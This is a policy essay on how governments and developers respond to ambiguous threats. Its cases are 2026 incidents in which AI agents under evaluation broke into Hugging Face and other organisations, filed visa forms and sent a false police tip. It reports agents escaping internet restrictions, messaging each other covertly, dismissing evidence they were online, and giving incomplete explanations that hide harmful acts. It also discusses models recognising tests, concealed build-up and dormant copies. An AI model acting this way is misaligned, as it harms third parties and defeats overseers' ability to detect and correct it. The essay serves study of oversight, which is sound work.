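A cheaper measure makes about as much difference as better evidence. If the signals are weaker but the measure costs only 2 per cent of the possible loss, the official can also act in week 3, when the probability is 3.3 per cent. This assumes that the cheap measure works as well as the expensive one, which it may not. If it averts only half as much of the loss, the official should wait until week 5.

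The outcome is much worse if the official insists on being 95 per cent sure before acting. The weaker signals would take 19 weeks to provide that much confidence, which is seven weeks after the last chance to prevent any of the harm. Even the stronger signals would take seven weeks, by which time acting would avert 42 per cent of the loss instead of 75 per cent.

Officials who face a slow threat therefore have reason to look for measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, which they can cancel if the threat turns out not to be real. Germany's 2011 advice to avoid raw salad vegetables was one such measure, and a government could plan graduated measures against AI systems in the same way. Boin and colleagues (2021) suggest treating an early intervention as an experiment, in which officials state what they expect, watch the results and adjust. Estimating the possible loss in advance also helps,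 because a larger *L* lowers the threshold for acting. Ekengren recommends basing such estimates on the damage that similar crises have done in neighbouring countries.

Simple precautions can take more work than they seem to. Installing the Windows fix seems a small job compared with the damage WannaCry did, but a hospital has to test an update first because it can stop old medical equipment from working. A trust that had received many urgent software warnings might reasonably have put this one in a queue.

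### What the model leaves out

The model resembles a well-known statistical method that Abraham Wald devised during the Second World War for inspecting goods such as ammunition one item at a time. After each item, the inspector accepts the batch, rejects it or tests another item. The inspector multiplies the likelihood ratios together, much as the official updates the odds, and stops when the product passes an upper or lower limit. If the inspector tolerates a 5 per cent risk of each kind of error, the upper limit is about 19. Eight signals with a ratio of 1.5 would pass it, as would three with a ratio of 3.

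Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. But unlike the danger from a batch of ammunition under inspection, a threat can grow while officials collect evidence. Even the most efficient test can then be too slow. In the example, an official who waited for eight signals would have lost two-thirds of the benefit of acting.

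The official's rule is cruder than Wald's in one respect, because it compares acting now only with never acting. Clearing the bar is a reason to consider acting, but sometimes it is better to wait a little longer. Suppose a signal appears in 60 per cent of weeks if the threat is real and 20 per cent if it is not. An official who has seen signals three weeks in a row could act at once, for an average net gain of about 6 per cent of *L*. Waiting up to two more weeks, and acting only if another signal appears, would gain about 7 per cent on average.

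Decisions also take longer when several people have to agree, because the government acts only once the most sceptical of them is convinced. With the stronger signals, one official following the rule would act in week 3. If a colleague with a veto wanted to be 90 per cent sure, the government would not act until week 7.

The model leaves out the harm done by false alarms. An official who acts on a probability of 3.3 per cent will be wrong about 29 times out of 30. This may be sensible if each action imposes little burden, but after a dozen false alarms people may stop complying, and the measure would then avert less of the loss than was assumed in the calculation. Boin and colleagues warn that a government can quickly lose public trust if it takes drastic measures while the threat is still uncertain. Modest measures that officials openly describe as precautions might do less damage, but repeating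 them could still wear out the public's patience.

Finally, the model assumes that the threat does not interfere with the signals. An intruder who deletes the records of suspicious log-ins can make an infected network look safe, and an official who does not suspect this will find each quiet week reassuring. If signals normally appear in 60 per cent of weeks when an intruder is present and 40 per cent when nobody is, six quiet weeks would lower the official's estimate of the probability of an intruder from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, even though the intruder had been there throughout.

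## What did governments do when AI agents broke into real systems in 2026?

Governments responded to the AI break-ins of 2026 with bills, inquiries, voluntary agreements and demands for faster reporting, none of which used an emergency power. The US government did force an AI model offline in June, but this was a month before any of the break-ins became public, and officials were worried about hackers misusing the model rather than about what it might do on its own.

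AI agents use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. In most of the known break-ins, a company was testing its own agents when they reached somebody else's systems.

### Six incidents and their dates

The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents broke into it during a test of their hacking ability. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic searched the records of its own tests and found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

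The table lists six incidents in the order they began. Most of the dates come from the companies' own accounts, and a dash means the date is still unclear.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | Traced to a developer's AI | Government told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models breach three organisations | From April | Anthropic | 24 July | – | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini | May | – | – | – | September |
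| A Claude model files US visa forms | May and August | Anthropic | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | – | – | 10 September | By early October |
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | By 16 July, with the culprit unknown | 16 July; OpenAI named on 21 July |
| A Claude model sends Philadelphia police a false murder tip | 18 July | Anthropic | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

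The models used forms open to anyone for the visa applications and the murder tip, so neither was a break-in. The State Department did not process any of the 20 applications, all of which were incomplete, and a spam filter stopped the tip before detectives saw it.

News reports differ on when the visa applications were filed. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025, while *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, from HuffPost's Greek edition, dates all 20 to 2026. The applications went unnoticed for more than a year if PJ Media is right, but HuffPost's date would mean that a Claude model was still filing them after Anthropic had started looking for this kind of behaviour.

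Most of the known delays came before the developer noticed anything. The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip 81 days after the model sent it. Anthropic did not know about it for the first 72 days, then took nine more to tell them. A rule that companies must report incidents as soon as they find them would therefore have shortened the delay by at most nine days. The Australian government heard about the Medicare portal incident after 84 days, but it is unclear how much of that time passed before anyone noticed.

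In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic says it reached two of the three affected organisations and that neither had detected the intrusion. The company found the incidents only by reviewing 141,006 test runs, six of which (about one in 23,500) had led to a breach. A disclosure by OpenAI had prompted the review. Without that disclosure, the three breaches might well never have been recorded in any database.

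Outsiders sometimes notice an attempted break-in. According to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, the research lab Transluce recorded agents that it thought were linked to OpenAI making a crude, unsuccessful attack on the US Department of Education's website. OpenAI has separately said that its agents had unintended contact with the websites of the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

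### What OpenAI knew before the attack on Hugging Face

According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the company had several warnings before its agents reached Hugging Face. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other and using the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were doing much the same. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

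On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software server, which their activity had crashed. The company took the server offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents had internet access again the next day.

The server was a decoy in Barry Turner's sense, a problem that distracts people from a more serious one. Responders saw a security hole and fixed it competently, but the managers in charge of incident response did not realise that the agents were communicating with each other, or why that mattered. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Its report does not show how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, so it is hard to judge how careless the 27 June decision was.

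Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole attack to an autonomous AI system. The company had already reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know whose system was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI did not know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attacker had reached any of OpenAI's data.

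The two companies identified the attacker by comparing evidence. A separate alert on 19 July led OpenAI to files that its agents had stored outside the company, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, but neither company had recognised the connection until then.

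Hugging Face could shut the intruder out without knowing who it was, as US agencies did in the SolarWinds case. But only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source, and it kept running its tests until it connected the tests to the attack. A government that wanted to order a shutdown on 16 July would not have known whom to order. On 19 July, agents took control of part of OpenAI's own network. Axios reports that agents could also read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

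### The official response, from July to December

Two days after OpenAI identified itself, a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, including a loss of control, and fine a company up to $20 million for each day it disobeyed. The department would have a true emergency power, but only if Congress passes the bill.

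British politicians were also discussing new AI laws, but not emergency action. The UK government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September listed no bill on the most advanced AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, mainly because of the risks to human rights.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded to the incidents more directly by signing *Executive Order N-9-26* on 18 September. The order mentions agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases "undetected for months". In it, Newsom asks state officials for recommendations by 16 November on several changes to the law, including a kill switch and wider reporting of loss-of-control incidents. He issued the order under his general authority as governor and did not declare an emergency. Although the order refers to responding swiftly, its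 other two deadlines are in May and December 2027 and concern laws that the state had already passed.

On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press describes it as voluntary in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The next day an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that the investigation began before OpenAI's disclosure. If so, it cannot have been a response to that disclosure.

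The federal government took a firmer tone in October, after Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force to oversee AI development and safety. Anthropic told the State Department about the visa forms on 8 October. On 9 October the Force said that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. It called this "not optional" but named no penalty for failing to comply, as TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* points out.

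The Force reacted within a day to incidents that Anthropic considered less serious than its earlier ones. This may be because the models had used the government's own websites this time, which would fit Alexandrova's finding that leaders pay more attention to violence close to home. But the Force was less than a week old, so it could not have reacted to the July incidents. It may also have wanted to establish its authority.

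The agencies then started to build a reporting system. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that, at its first formal meeting, the Force put a senior defence official in charge of designing the system. The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance on preparing for incidents in which an agent seriously oversteps its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. They asked developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what their agents had done and strengthen the controls before restarting a system.

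Such reports could help officials tell new dangers from familiar security problems, but Hoefer warns that prosecutors and plaintiffs' lawyers would also want a frank account of what a company knew and when. Companies might therefore write less candid reports or look less hard for incidents. Looking less hard would be worse, because most of the known delay comes before incidents are discovered.

In November's midterm elections the Democrats won both houses of Congress, but the old Congress sits until January. During this lame-duck session, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the caucus will also respond rapidly when AI systems malfunction, using members' contacts in industry and the intelligence community to find out what happened. It can inform Congress but cannot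 order anything. A Democratic representative was also rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting, possibly without the support of its Republican co-author.

### The order against Claude Fable 5

The US government acted much more forcefully in June, when no harm was publicly known. On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for selected security partners. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

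Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards, that made the model identify security flaws in software. An administration official told Axios that the government had asked Anthropic to pause the release but failed to persuade it (*Scoop*, 2026). The order then arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and received no detailed explanation beforehand, according to a person close to the company quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

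The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation a new regulation would need. The government had used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

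The order's legal basis was doubtful. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, although the order covered foreigners of every nationality. It also cited a law that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. When someone abroad sends Fable 5 a question and gets an answer, the model stays on its servers, so it is unclear that Anthropic has exported anything. In January the House had passed a bill extending export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing controls may not have covered it.

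The letter relied on ordinary export law and did not require the President to declare an emergency. But it worked much like an emergency power, because it let officials act faster and with fewer checks once they believed national security was at stake. Fable 5 is therefore an exception to the pattern of governments waiting for visible harm. The officials had an advantage over anyone investigating the Hugging Face attack in mid-July, because they knew exactly which product worried them and who made it.

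It is harder to say whether they were right to be worried. Former White House AI adviser David Sacks said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion, but a reporter told PBS that many security experts who had seen Amazon's report also thought the government had overreacted.

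Politics may have lowered the government's threshold for acting. The administration and Anthropic had been fighting for months over military uses of AI, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Unnamed sources in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) blamed personality clashes and the speed of the technology for the government's use of such a blunt measure. The case shows that officials can act on a warning alone, but not that they would do so against a company they were on good terms with.

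The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and had promised the government earlier access to future models. The order was easy to reverse, as a precaution against an uncertain threat should be, but it was disruptive, because a ban aimed at foreigners had also cut off every American user.

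The department is not known to have sent OpenAI a similar letter in July, even though OpenAI's agents had actually broken into another company. Such an order would have done less in this case, because the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype with no public access to cut off, and OpenAI had begun to contain it before the public knew its name. Export controls are also a poor tool against a model that causes trouble from inside an American company's network.

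### The developers' own pauses

After the July break-in, the developers stopped their own systems well before any government told them to. On 20 July, the day OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, it blocked the hacking test they had been taking. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work with the family of models responsible, and on 25 July it stopped training and running the main model, but on 29 July it found another version still running.

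Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on 23 July, the first day of its review, as soon as it saw signs that Claude might have reached the internet and before it had confirmed any break-ins. In October, after finding the visa forms and the false tip, it cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

OpenAI's later pauses went beyond the models that had attacked Hugging Face. Its *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in August in part of the training of its latest models, and a longer delay to its largest planned training run. In September, OpenAI announced a much broader pause after an agent in training got past its internet restrictions. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests.

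Developers can act sooner than governments because they hold the records and can stop a test without proving anything to a court. Pausing a test also costs much less than suspending a product. Anthropic stopped its tests on a suspicion in July, but in June it had refused to withdraw Fable 5 over a jailbreak it considered minor. The government and the company had much the same report, so their disagreement was about how much evidence should be enough and who should bear the consequences of being wrong.

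The pauses are also weaker evidence of early recognition than they appear. OpenAI let its test continue on 27 June and blocked it 23 days later, when another company had already been harmed. Anthropic looked for break-ins only after OpenAI had disclosed one. A company that pauses voluntarily can also decide when to resume, as OpenAI did on 7 July.

Anthropic's explanation of its own incidents also changed. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet while the models had been told they were offline. When it reassessed the incidents in September, it put more weight on the models' behaviour. It found that Claude tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet, and was sometimes willing to do harm to finish a task. Officials who chose a remedy in July would have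 relied on the first explanation, which calls for better test equipment. A reckless model might need retraining or restriction wherever people use it.

### Were the break-ins focusing events?

The attack on Hugging Face comes close to meeting all of Birkland's conditions for a focusing event. It was sudden, and OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. The public and most officials seem to have learned who was responsible on the same day. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. This harm was modest, but people could easily imagine the same agents inside a hospital or a power company.

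The other incidents fit less well. Most were weeks or months old when the public heard of them, and the developer usually knew first. Like the loss of ozone, they had no clear date as events until somebody published the findings. They were also becoming more common. By October TVN24 was describing the visa forms as the latest in a long series, and if Birkland is right about frequent events, later disclosures may attract less attention.

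The break-ins reached the political agenda within days, although they injured nobody. One reason may be that groups wanting tighter control of AI were ready to praise a specific bill, whereas after Three Mile Island the well-organised groups were those defending nuclear power. A proposal that appears two days after a disclosure was probably already in preparation.

But a new bill is weak evidence of attention, because a single member can introduce one. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, was one of more than 9,900 bills introduced in the House during that Congress. Newsom's order is better evidence because it cites the incidents as a reason for acting. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, but some of them may have objected to a nearby data centre and had no opinion about rogue agents.

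The agent incidents competed with other events for Congress's attention. The AI measures with the most momentum in the lame-duck session concerned chip exports to China, after a scandal involving the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Lau and colleagues report that the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Lawmakers had a familiar party to blame for the scandal and had been debating a remedy for months, whereas they were still working out what companies should report about their agents.

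None of this attention showed whether officials would use an emergency power in time, because there was little left for an emergency order to stop. Hugging Face had contained the attack before it told the public, and OpenAI's agents were under control within days of being identified. When Anthropic reported the October incidents, the Super Intelligence Force said the activity had already stopped.

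## Could an AI failure stay ambiguous until it is too late to act?

An AI failure could stay ambiguous for too long, but only if several things go wrong together. This is most plausible for a system that hides what it is doing, and for a slow loss of human influence that nobody experiences as a failure. It is less plausible for noisy break-ins like those of 2026. The argument has four premises:

1. In some failures, the decisive period ends before there is any large visible harm.
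2. The evidence available during that period also fits a software bug, human misuse or ordinary change.
3. Governments will not use emergency powers on such evidence.
4. Nobody else will act in time.

All four must be true of the same failure. If they were independent and each 70 per cent likely, the chance of all four would be only 24 per cent. But they are not independent, because ambiguous evidence is one of the main reasons a government or company would hold back.

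### Steps that hurt nobody at the time

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) looks for developments after which governments could no longer restrain AI even if they wanted to. Several would injure nobody when they happened. For example, a company might train a model that can do AI research by itself, or a thief might copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a few chips are enough to run it. The weights of the best openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If copies may have spread, nobody can prove that all of them are gone.

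Barnett thinks no reliable sign will show when such a point is near. Estimates of how fast the computing power required for training is falling range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years at the low end of that range, and about 28 at the high end. A rule that restricted only large data centres might therefore work for years or fail almost at once.

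Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has called for a halt to advanced AI development. He wants governments to be able to ban large training runs worldwide and check that their rivals comply, and his deadlines apply to that demanding plan. A government could miss those deadlines and still have time to stop one company from using one dangerous model. But the first premise requires only *some* failures of this kind, and the theft of a sufficiently dangerous model would be one.

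Delay also leaves officials with more damaging options. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out a series of responses to an AI system that deliberately resists control, from closer monitoring and isolating particular machines to shutting down power supplies despite catastrophic side effects. If officials wait for proof, only the drastic measures may still work, and those are the hardest to justify. Gruetzemacher adds that some failures could unfold faster than people can make decisions.

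### Why the developer holds most of the evidence

Outsiders usually see only what an AI system does to them. The developer may also have the instructions the system received, a log of its steps and its safety test results, and can rerun the model under similar conditions. If a hospital's computers fail, the cause might be a faulty update, a criminal using an AI tool, or an AI agent that has exceeded its instructions. The hospital's own records might look much the same in the last two cases, and only the developer could tell them apart. In July 2026, Hugging Face knew that an AI system had attacked it but did not know whose system it was.

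A developer that isn't hiding anything may still fail to share evidence, because it never looked for it or has deleted the relevant records. If a company keeps old conversations only when its safety filters flag them, it will lose the record of any dangerous request the filters miss. When someone runs an openly available model on their own computers, the developer may have no records at all.

Some developers will also have reasons to conceal a serious failure, because the company best placed to discover one is usually the one that would suffer most from the lawsuits, bad publicity and new restrictions. Barnett warns that, without better access to developers' work, officials might not learn of a dangerous model before its release. According to The Future Society's *AI Security Policy*, California, New York and the European Union now require developers to report AI incidents. These requirements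 reduce deliberate concealment, but a company will not report an incident it has mistaken for a routine bug.

### Can an AI system explain itself?

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes two ways this "chain of thought" can mislead an investigator who reads it to establish the cause of an incident: it may lack faithfulness or monitorability. Reasoning is *faithful* if it accurately describes the computation inside the model, and *monitorable* if a reader can detect from it what influenced the model's behaviour.

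Researchers cannot observe faithfulness directly, so they test whether the reasoning helps predict what the model will do. They show a predictor the model's answer and reasoning on one question, then ask it to predict the model's answer to a slightly different one. To measure monitorability, they change something that alters the model's answer and check whether a monitor can detect that influence from the reasoning alone.

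*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews research showing that a model can appear faithful and still leave out a key factor. For example, an agent might delete a company's backup files and write that it is freeing disk space. That explanation may be true but incomplete, and an investigator who reads it will probably conclude that the agent was careless. Such omissions are much easier for a monitor to catch in some model families than in others.

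Officials also lack a common standard for judging how far to trust a particular model's reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure and report faithfulness differently. Google DeepMind does not systematically include such results in its safety framework reports, although it has studied faithfulness elsewhere.

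Safety tests have a related weakness called evaluation awareness, in which a model shows signs of recognising a test and may behave differently as a result. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9 per cent of the transcripts from one evaluation. The model may have recognised the test more often without mentioning it. OpenAI found that training against covert misbehaviour reduced it but also made models more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the test.

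Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous. A safe model always passes a certain test, while a dangerous one passes half the time if it does not recognise the test and every time if it does. After five independent passes, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 0.3 per cent if it cannot recognise the test. If it can, the chance stays at 10 per cent, because a dangerous model would pass as often as a safe one.

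Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, and a single awareness rate does not show where. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. Because models also interpret tests in different ways, with different effects on their behaviour (*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, 2026), a model that mentions being tested more often is not necessarily more deceptive.

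Written reasoning is still useful evidence. *Lie to Me* cites a comparison in which models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than other models. Training a model to reason more efficiently also does not always make its reasoning harder to monitor. But while a written plan to deceive an operator is a strong reason to investigate, an innocent explanation is only weak reassurance. The second premise is therefore most plausible when the developer's records contain nothing incriminating.

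### Acting without a clear culprit

The third premise is generally false. Many emergency laws allow officials to act before they know the cause of a threat, and the US government forced Claude Fable 5 offline on the basis of a warning. China has also started to plan for AI emergencies. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China classes AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and that in September 2025 a national standards committee issued a guide to emergencies involving generative AI.

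The evidence in the Fable 5 case pointed to a particular system. A failure could more plausibly stay ambiguous until it is too late to act if the evidence did not. A plan can shorten the delay by settling beforehand who will act and with what authority, resources and expertise. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) says governments need to know this well before an AI system crosses a dangerous threshold. The Future Society says that no US federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses one.

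The fourth premise is that if governments hold back, a developer won't stop its own system either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason. In its model of a race to build AGI, the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster harms everyone, so a company gains little by letting a rival go first.

In a simplified version with made-up numbers, a company values winning the race at 100 and losing it at 0. It thinks there is a 10 per cent chance, whoever wins, of a disaster it values at −200. Winning is then worth 80 and losing −20, a difference of 100. If a warning shot convinces the company that the value of a disaster would be −400, the values of winning and losing fall to 60 and −40. The difference is still 100, so the company has the same reason to race even though it is more frightened.

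A warning shot can speed up the race if a company thinks it is more careful than its rival. For example, a company might expect a 10 per cent chance of disaster if it wins and a 20 per cent chance if its rival does. Doubling the loss from a disaster, from 200 to 400, would raise the company's advantage from winning from 120 to 140.

The developers' pauses in 2026 show that the model omits some of a company's reasons to stop. A company that causes an accident may face lawsuits and lose customers even if its rivals do not, and the model predicts that a warning shot will matter if it leads to rules that make companies pay. A company also loses much less by stopping a test for a few weeks than by abandoning the race, so the model better predicts whether a company would permanently give up a valuable system than whether it would pause one.

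### Four ways a failure could unfold

The four scenarios below are hypothetical. They differ in what people can see, whom they blame and how much time they have.

| Scenario | What people can see | Who or what they blame | Time left when the danger is clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed build-up, then sudden action | Very little until the end | Nobody at first, then the AI system | Little or none |
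| Sabotage blamed on a human attacker | Serious damage | A criminal group or a foreign state | Depends on how long the mistake lasts |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Many changes, some of them welcome | Markets, politics or nobody | Possibly years, but nobody knows how many |
| Small failures that become normal | Every incident that somebody reports | A particular bug or company | Unclear, since no incident stands out |

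In one scenario, an AI system behaves well while it secretly gains computing power and money or copies itself, and it acts openly only when people can no longer stop it. This is one version of what *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls the "decisive" hypothesis, in which catastrophe comes as an abrupt, large-scale event.

A warning system that relies on incidents getting steadily worse could miss an AI failure whose early signs are ambiguous. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades the signs of losing control by level. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in systems already in use, level 3 is a consistent pattern, level 4 includes strategic concealment and measurable harm, and level 5 is a fundamental breakdown of control. A system that concealed its behaviour well might produce only occasional anomalies at level 2 and then jump to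 level 5. Developers might still detect it from other signs, such as unexplained use of computing power.

Suppose an AI agent disables part of a power grid using stolen passwords and software that a foreign intelligence service has used before. The damage would be obvious, but investigators would probably suspect that service rather than an AI. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise on a similar problem, in which participants playing members of the US National Security Council faced a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Establishing who or what was behind the attack emerged as a key need in shaping the international response.

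A government can disconnect the damaged network even if it blames the wrong attacker. But that mistake could lead it to retaliate against an innocent country while the AI agent keeps running elsewhere. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI system that resists control might leave dormant copies of itself on other devices. A repair crew that thinks it has dealt with ordinary malware might reconnect the grid without looking for them.

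The third premise takes a different form here. The government may use emergency powers quickly and confidently, but against the wrong target.

**Gradual loss of influence.** In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a danger that does not require any AI system to seek power or disobey. They argue that economies and states serve people's interests partly because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over this work, people lose the ability to strike, withhold taxes or refuse orders, and elections may continue but matter less.

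Prosperity could hide the change. Labour has received around 60 per cent of American national output for over a century. If that share fell by one percentage point a year while the economy grew by 5 per cent a year, labour would receive only 40 per cent of output after 20 years. Its total income would still have risen every year and would be 77 per cent higher. Workers would have little reason to see any of those years as the start of an emergency.

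An inquiry would not find a fault either, because each AI system may have done exactly what its owner wanted. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking indicators such as AI's share of economic output and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. However, they leave open where the tipping points are, so an official could watch these numbers get worse without knowing when it would be too late to act.

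In Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis, catastrophe also builds gradually but ends with a visible shock. Smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. In her 2040 scenario, people first see security breaches in household devices as isolated and only later recognise a pattern. The final shock might be modest enough for a healthier society to survive. The shock would meet the legal definition of an emergency, but an emergency order could not quickly restore society's lost resilience.

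The philosopher Petr Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that both accounts make people far too passive. He objects that nearly all the feedback loops in these accounts make the danger worse, whereas real societies interpret what is happening to them, form movements and resist. Societies may even react before the technology arrives, just as frightened depositors can ruin a sound bank by believing that it is about to fail. He calls a social upheaval caused by the expectation of extremely advanced AI a "social singularity".

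Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist. They argue that companies that profit from replacing workers can use their wealth to influence politics and culture, and that remedies can move the problem elsewhere. For example, if a government supports everyone who has lost a job, citizens depend more on the state while the state depends less on them. Jedlička is right to expect opposition, but it has to come while people still have some leverage. A general strike early in automation could stop an economy, but one held after machines had taken over most of the work might achieve very little.

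In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent part of life as agents spread. People might then accept small failures as normal, much as they do computer viruses, fixing each one competently without asking what they mean together.

The *Challenger* disaster shows how experts can get used to a warning. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the space shuttle's boosters on several earlier flights, all of which landed safely. Managers came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk, a process the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. In January 1986 a seal failed and seven astronauts died.

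Growing dependence on AI could make a similar mistake more likely. A company that uses an agent for a few minor tasks can switch it off after a strange incident with little disruption. If the agent later runs the company's payments, deliveries and customer service, managers will have a strong reason to call the same incident a minor bug.

### Why the alarm might come early

There is a good case that people will recognise a dangerous AI system in time, because early failures are likely to be clumsy. A system can probably do some damage before it can plan well, hide what it has done and avoid every mistake. OpenAI's agents, for example, crashed an internal server before they attacked Hugging Face. If early systems make ten independent attempts to escape control, and people have only a 20 per cent chance of noticing each one, people have an 89 per cent chance of noticing at least one.

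The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the ten attempts are independent. If they all exploit the same gap in monitoring, the chance of noticing at least one may be close to 20 per cent. The obvious failures of 2026 also don't show that failures are usually obvious, since subtle ones are less likely to become known. Noticing a failure doesn't guarantee that people will act on it, either. OpenAI's staff saw their agents misbehaving in June and let the test continue.

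Leaders may also be quicker to act on AI than on other hazards because it threatens them personally. A flood in a distant province rarely endangers a president's power, but an AI system that nobody can control might take it away. Governments often respond to possible coups and hostile armies long before anyone has been hurt, and they understood the importance of nuclear weapons before the first one exploded.

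But the nuclear example shows that early recognition doesn't always lead to restraint. The United States built the bomb partly because it feared Germany would build one first. After the war, Washington and Moscow both said they wanted nuclear disarmament but could not agree on how to do it. A leader who thinks AI could decide who holds power might shut down a dangerous system or hurry to build a more powerful one.

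The early alarm might also come from developers, who can stop a test if they suspect a problem, or from a public angry about something else. Large job losses, for example, could create support for strict limits on AI without any AI system escaping human control. This would make the fourth premise false even if nobody had understood the greater danger.

### What turns an accident into a warning

Many people who worry about AI expect a smaller disaster to alert governments to the danger before a larger one happens. Critics reply that a disaster warns only people who are already prepared to see it as a warning.

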